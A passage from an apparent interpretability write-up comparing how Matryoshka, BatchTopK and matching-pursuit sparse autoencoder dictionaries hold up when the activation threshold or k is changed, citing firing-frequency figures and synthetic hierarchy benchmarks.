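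Raising the threshold instead lowers L0 across the whole dictionary. The L0 of each prefix shows how often the latents in each group fire on average, and so what share of their firings they would have to keep to stay above 1 in 100,000 tokens:

| Position in the dictionary | Active latents per token | Average firing frequency | Share of firings it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 22 | 0.95% | 0.1% |
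| 2,305–4,608 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 4,609–9,216 | 2 | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 0.02% | 4.6% |
| 18,433–36,864 | 3 | 0.02% | 6.1% |

The figures for the later groups are rough, because they come from differences between rounded averages. But an average latent in the first group fires almost 60 times as often as one in the last, so it could lose a much larger share of its firings and stay in use. Early latents should be more likely to survive a higher threshold, unless they are much weaker than late ones when they fire. This is a prediction, because Bussmann and colleagues don't report activation sizes by position or count which latents survive.

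The Matryoshka loss optimises reconstructions that use only the first latents in the dictionary, up to several cutoffs, while raising the threshold removes the weakest latents wherever they are in the dictionary. Training generally hasn't optimised the sum that remains, so there is no direct reason to expect lower reconstruction error than with BatchTopK after the threshold is raised.

The closest evidence on retraining comes from Song and colleagues, who found that Matryoshka dictionaries matched each other less well across random seeds than BatchTopK ones did. Their scores average over all positions in the dictionary, so general latents near the start could still recur reliably while specific ones vary. Martin-Linares and Ling distilled a core from the first part of the dictionary, but it can't show whether those latents recur on their own, because they copied its encoder directions from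 one run to the next. A better test would be to match the latents of the first prefix separately from the rest.

### Matching pursuit and the order of selection

Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, so the first 32 latents chosen on an input, and their values, are the same whether the encoder stops at 32 or 64. As in TopK, a latent survives a lower $k$ only if it is chosen early enough on some inputs.

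*From Flat to Hierarchical* found that directions in the matching-pursuit dictionary overlapped more than TopK's overall, but less among latents that fired together. Dropping latents at a lower $k$ should therefore add less error from overlaps among the dropped latents.

On the tree of 20 features, matching pursuit did better than the Matryoshka design. It kept parent and child features apart without distorting the relations between children of the same parent, as long as those children weren't too similar. When they were very similar, it lost both kinds of structure, and when they were more similar still, it kept only the separation between parents and children.

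The larger synthetic test in *SynthSAEBench* gave the opposite ranking for feature recovery. Its data also contains hierarchies, with 10,880 of its 16,384 features arranged in 128 trees, so the presence of hierarchy can't explain the difference. More likely reasons are the overlap between its features, which matching pursuit seemed to benefit from, and a shortage of latents, which was absent from the test with the 20-feature tree.
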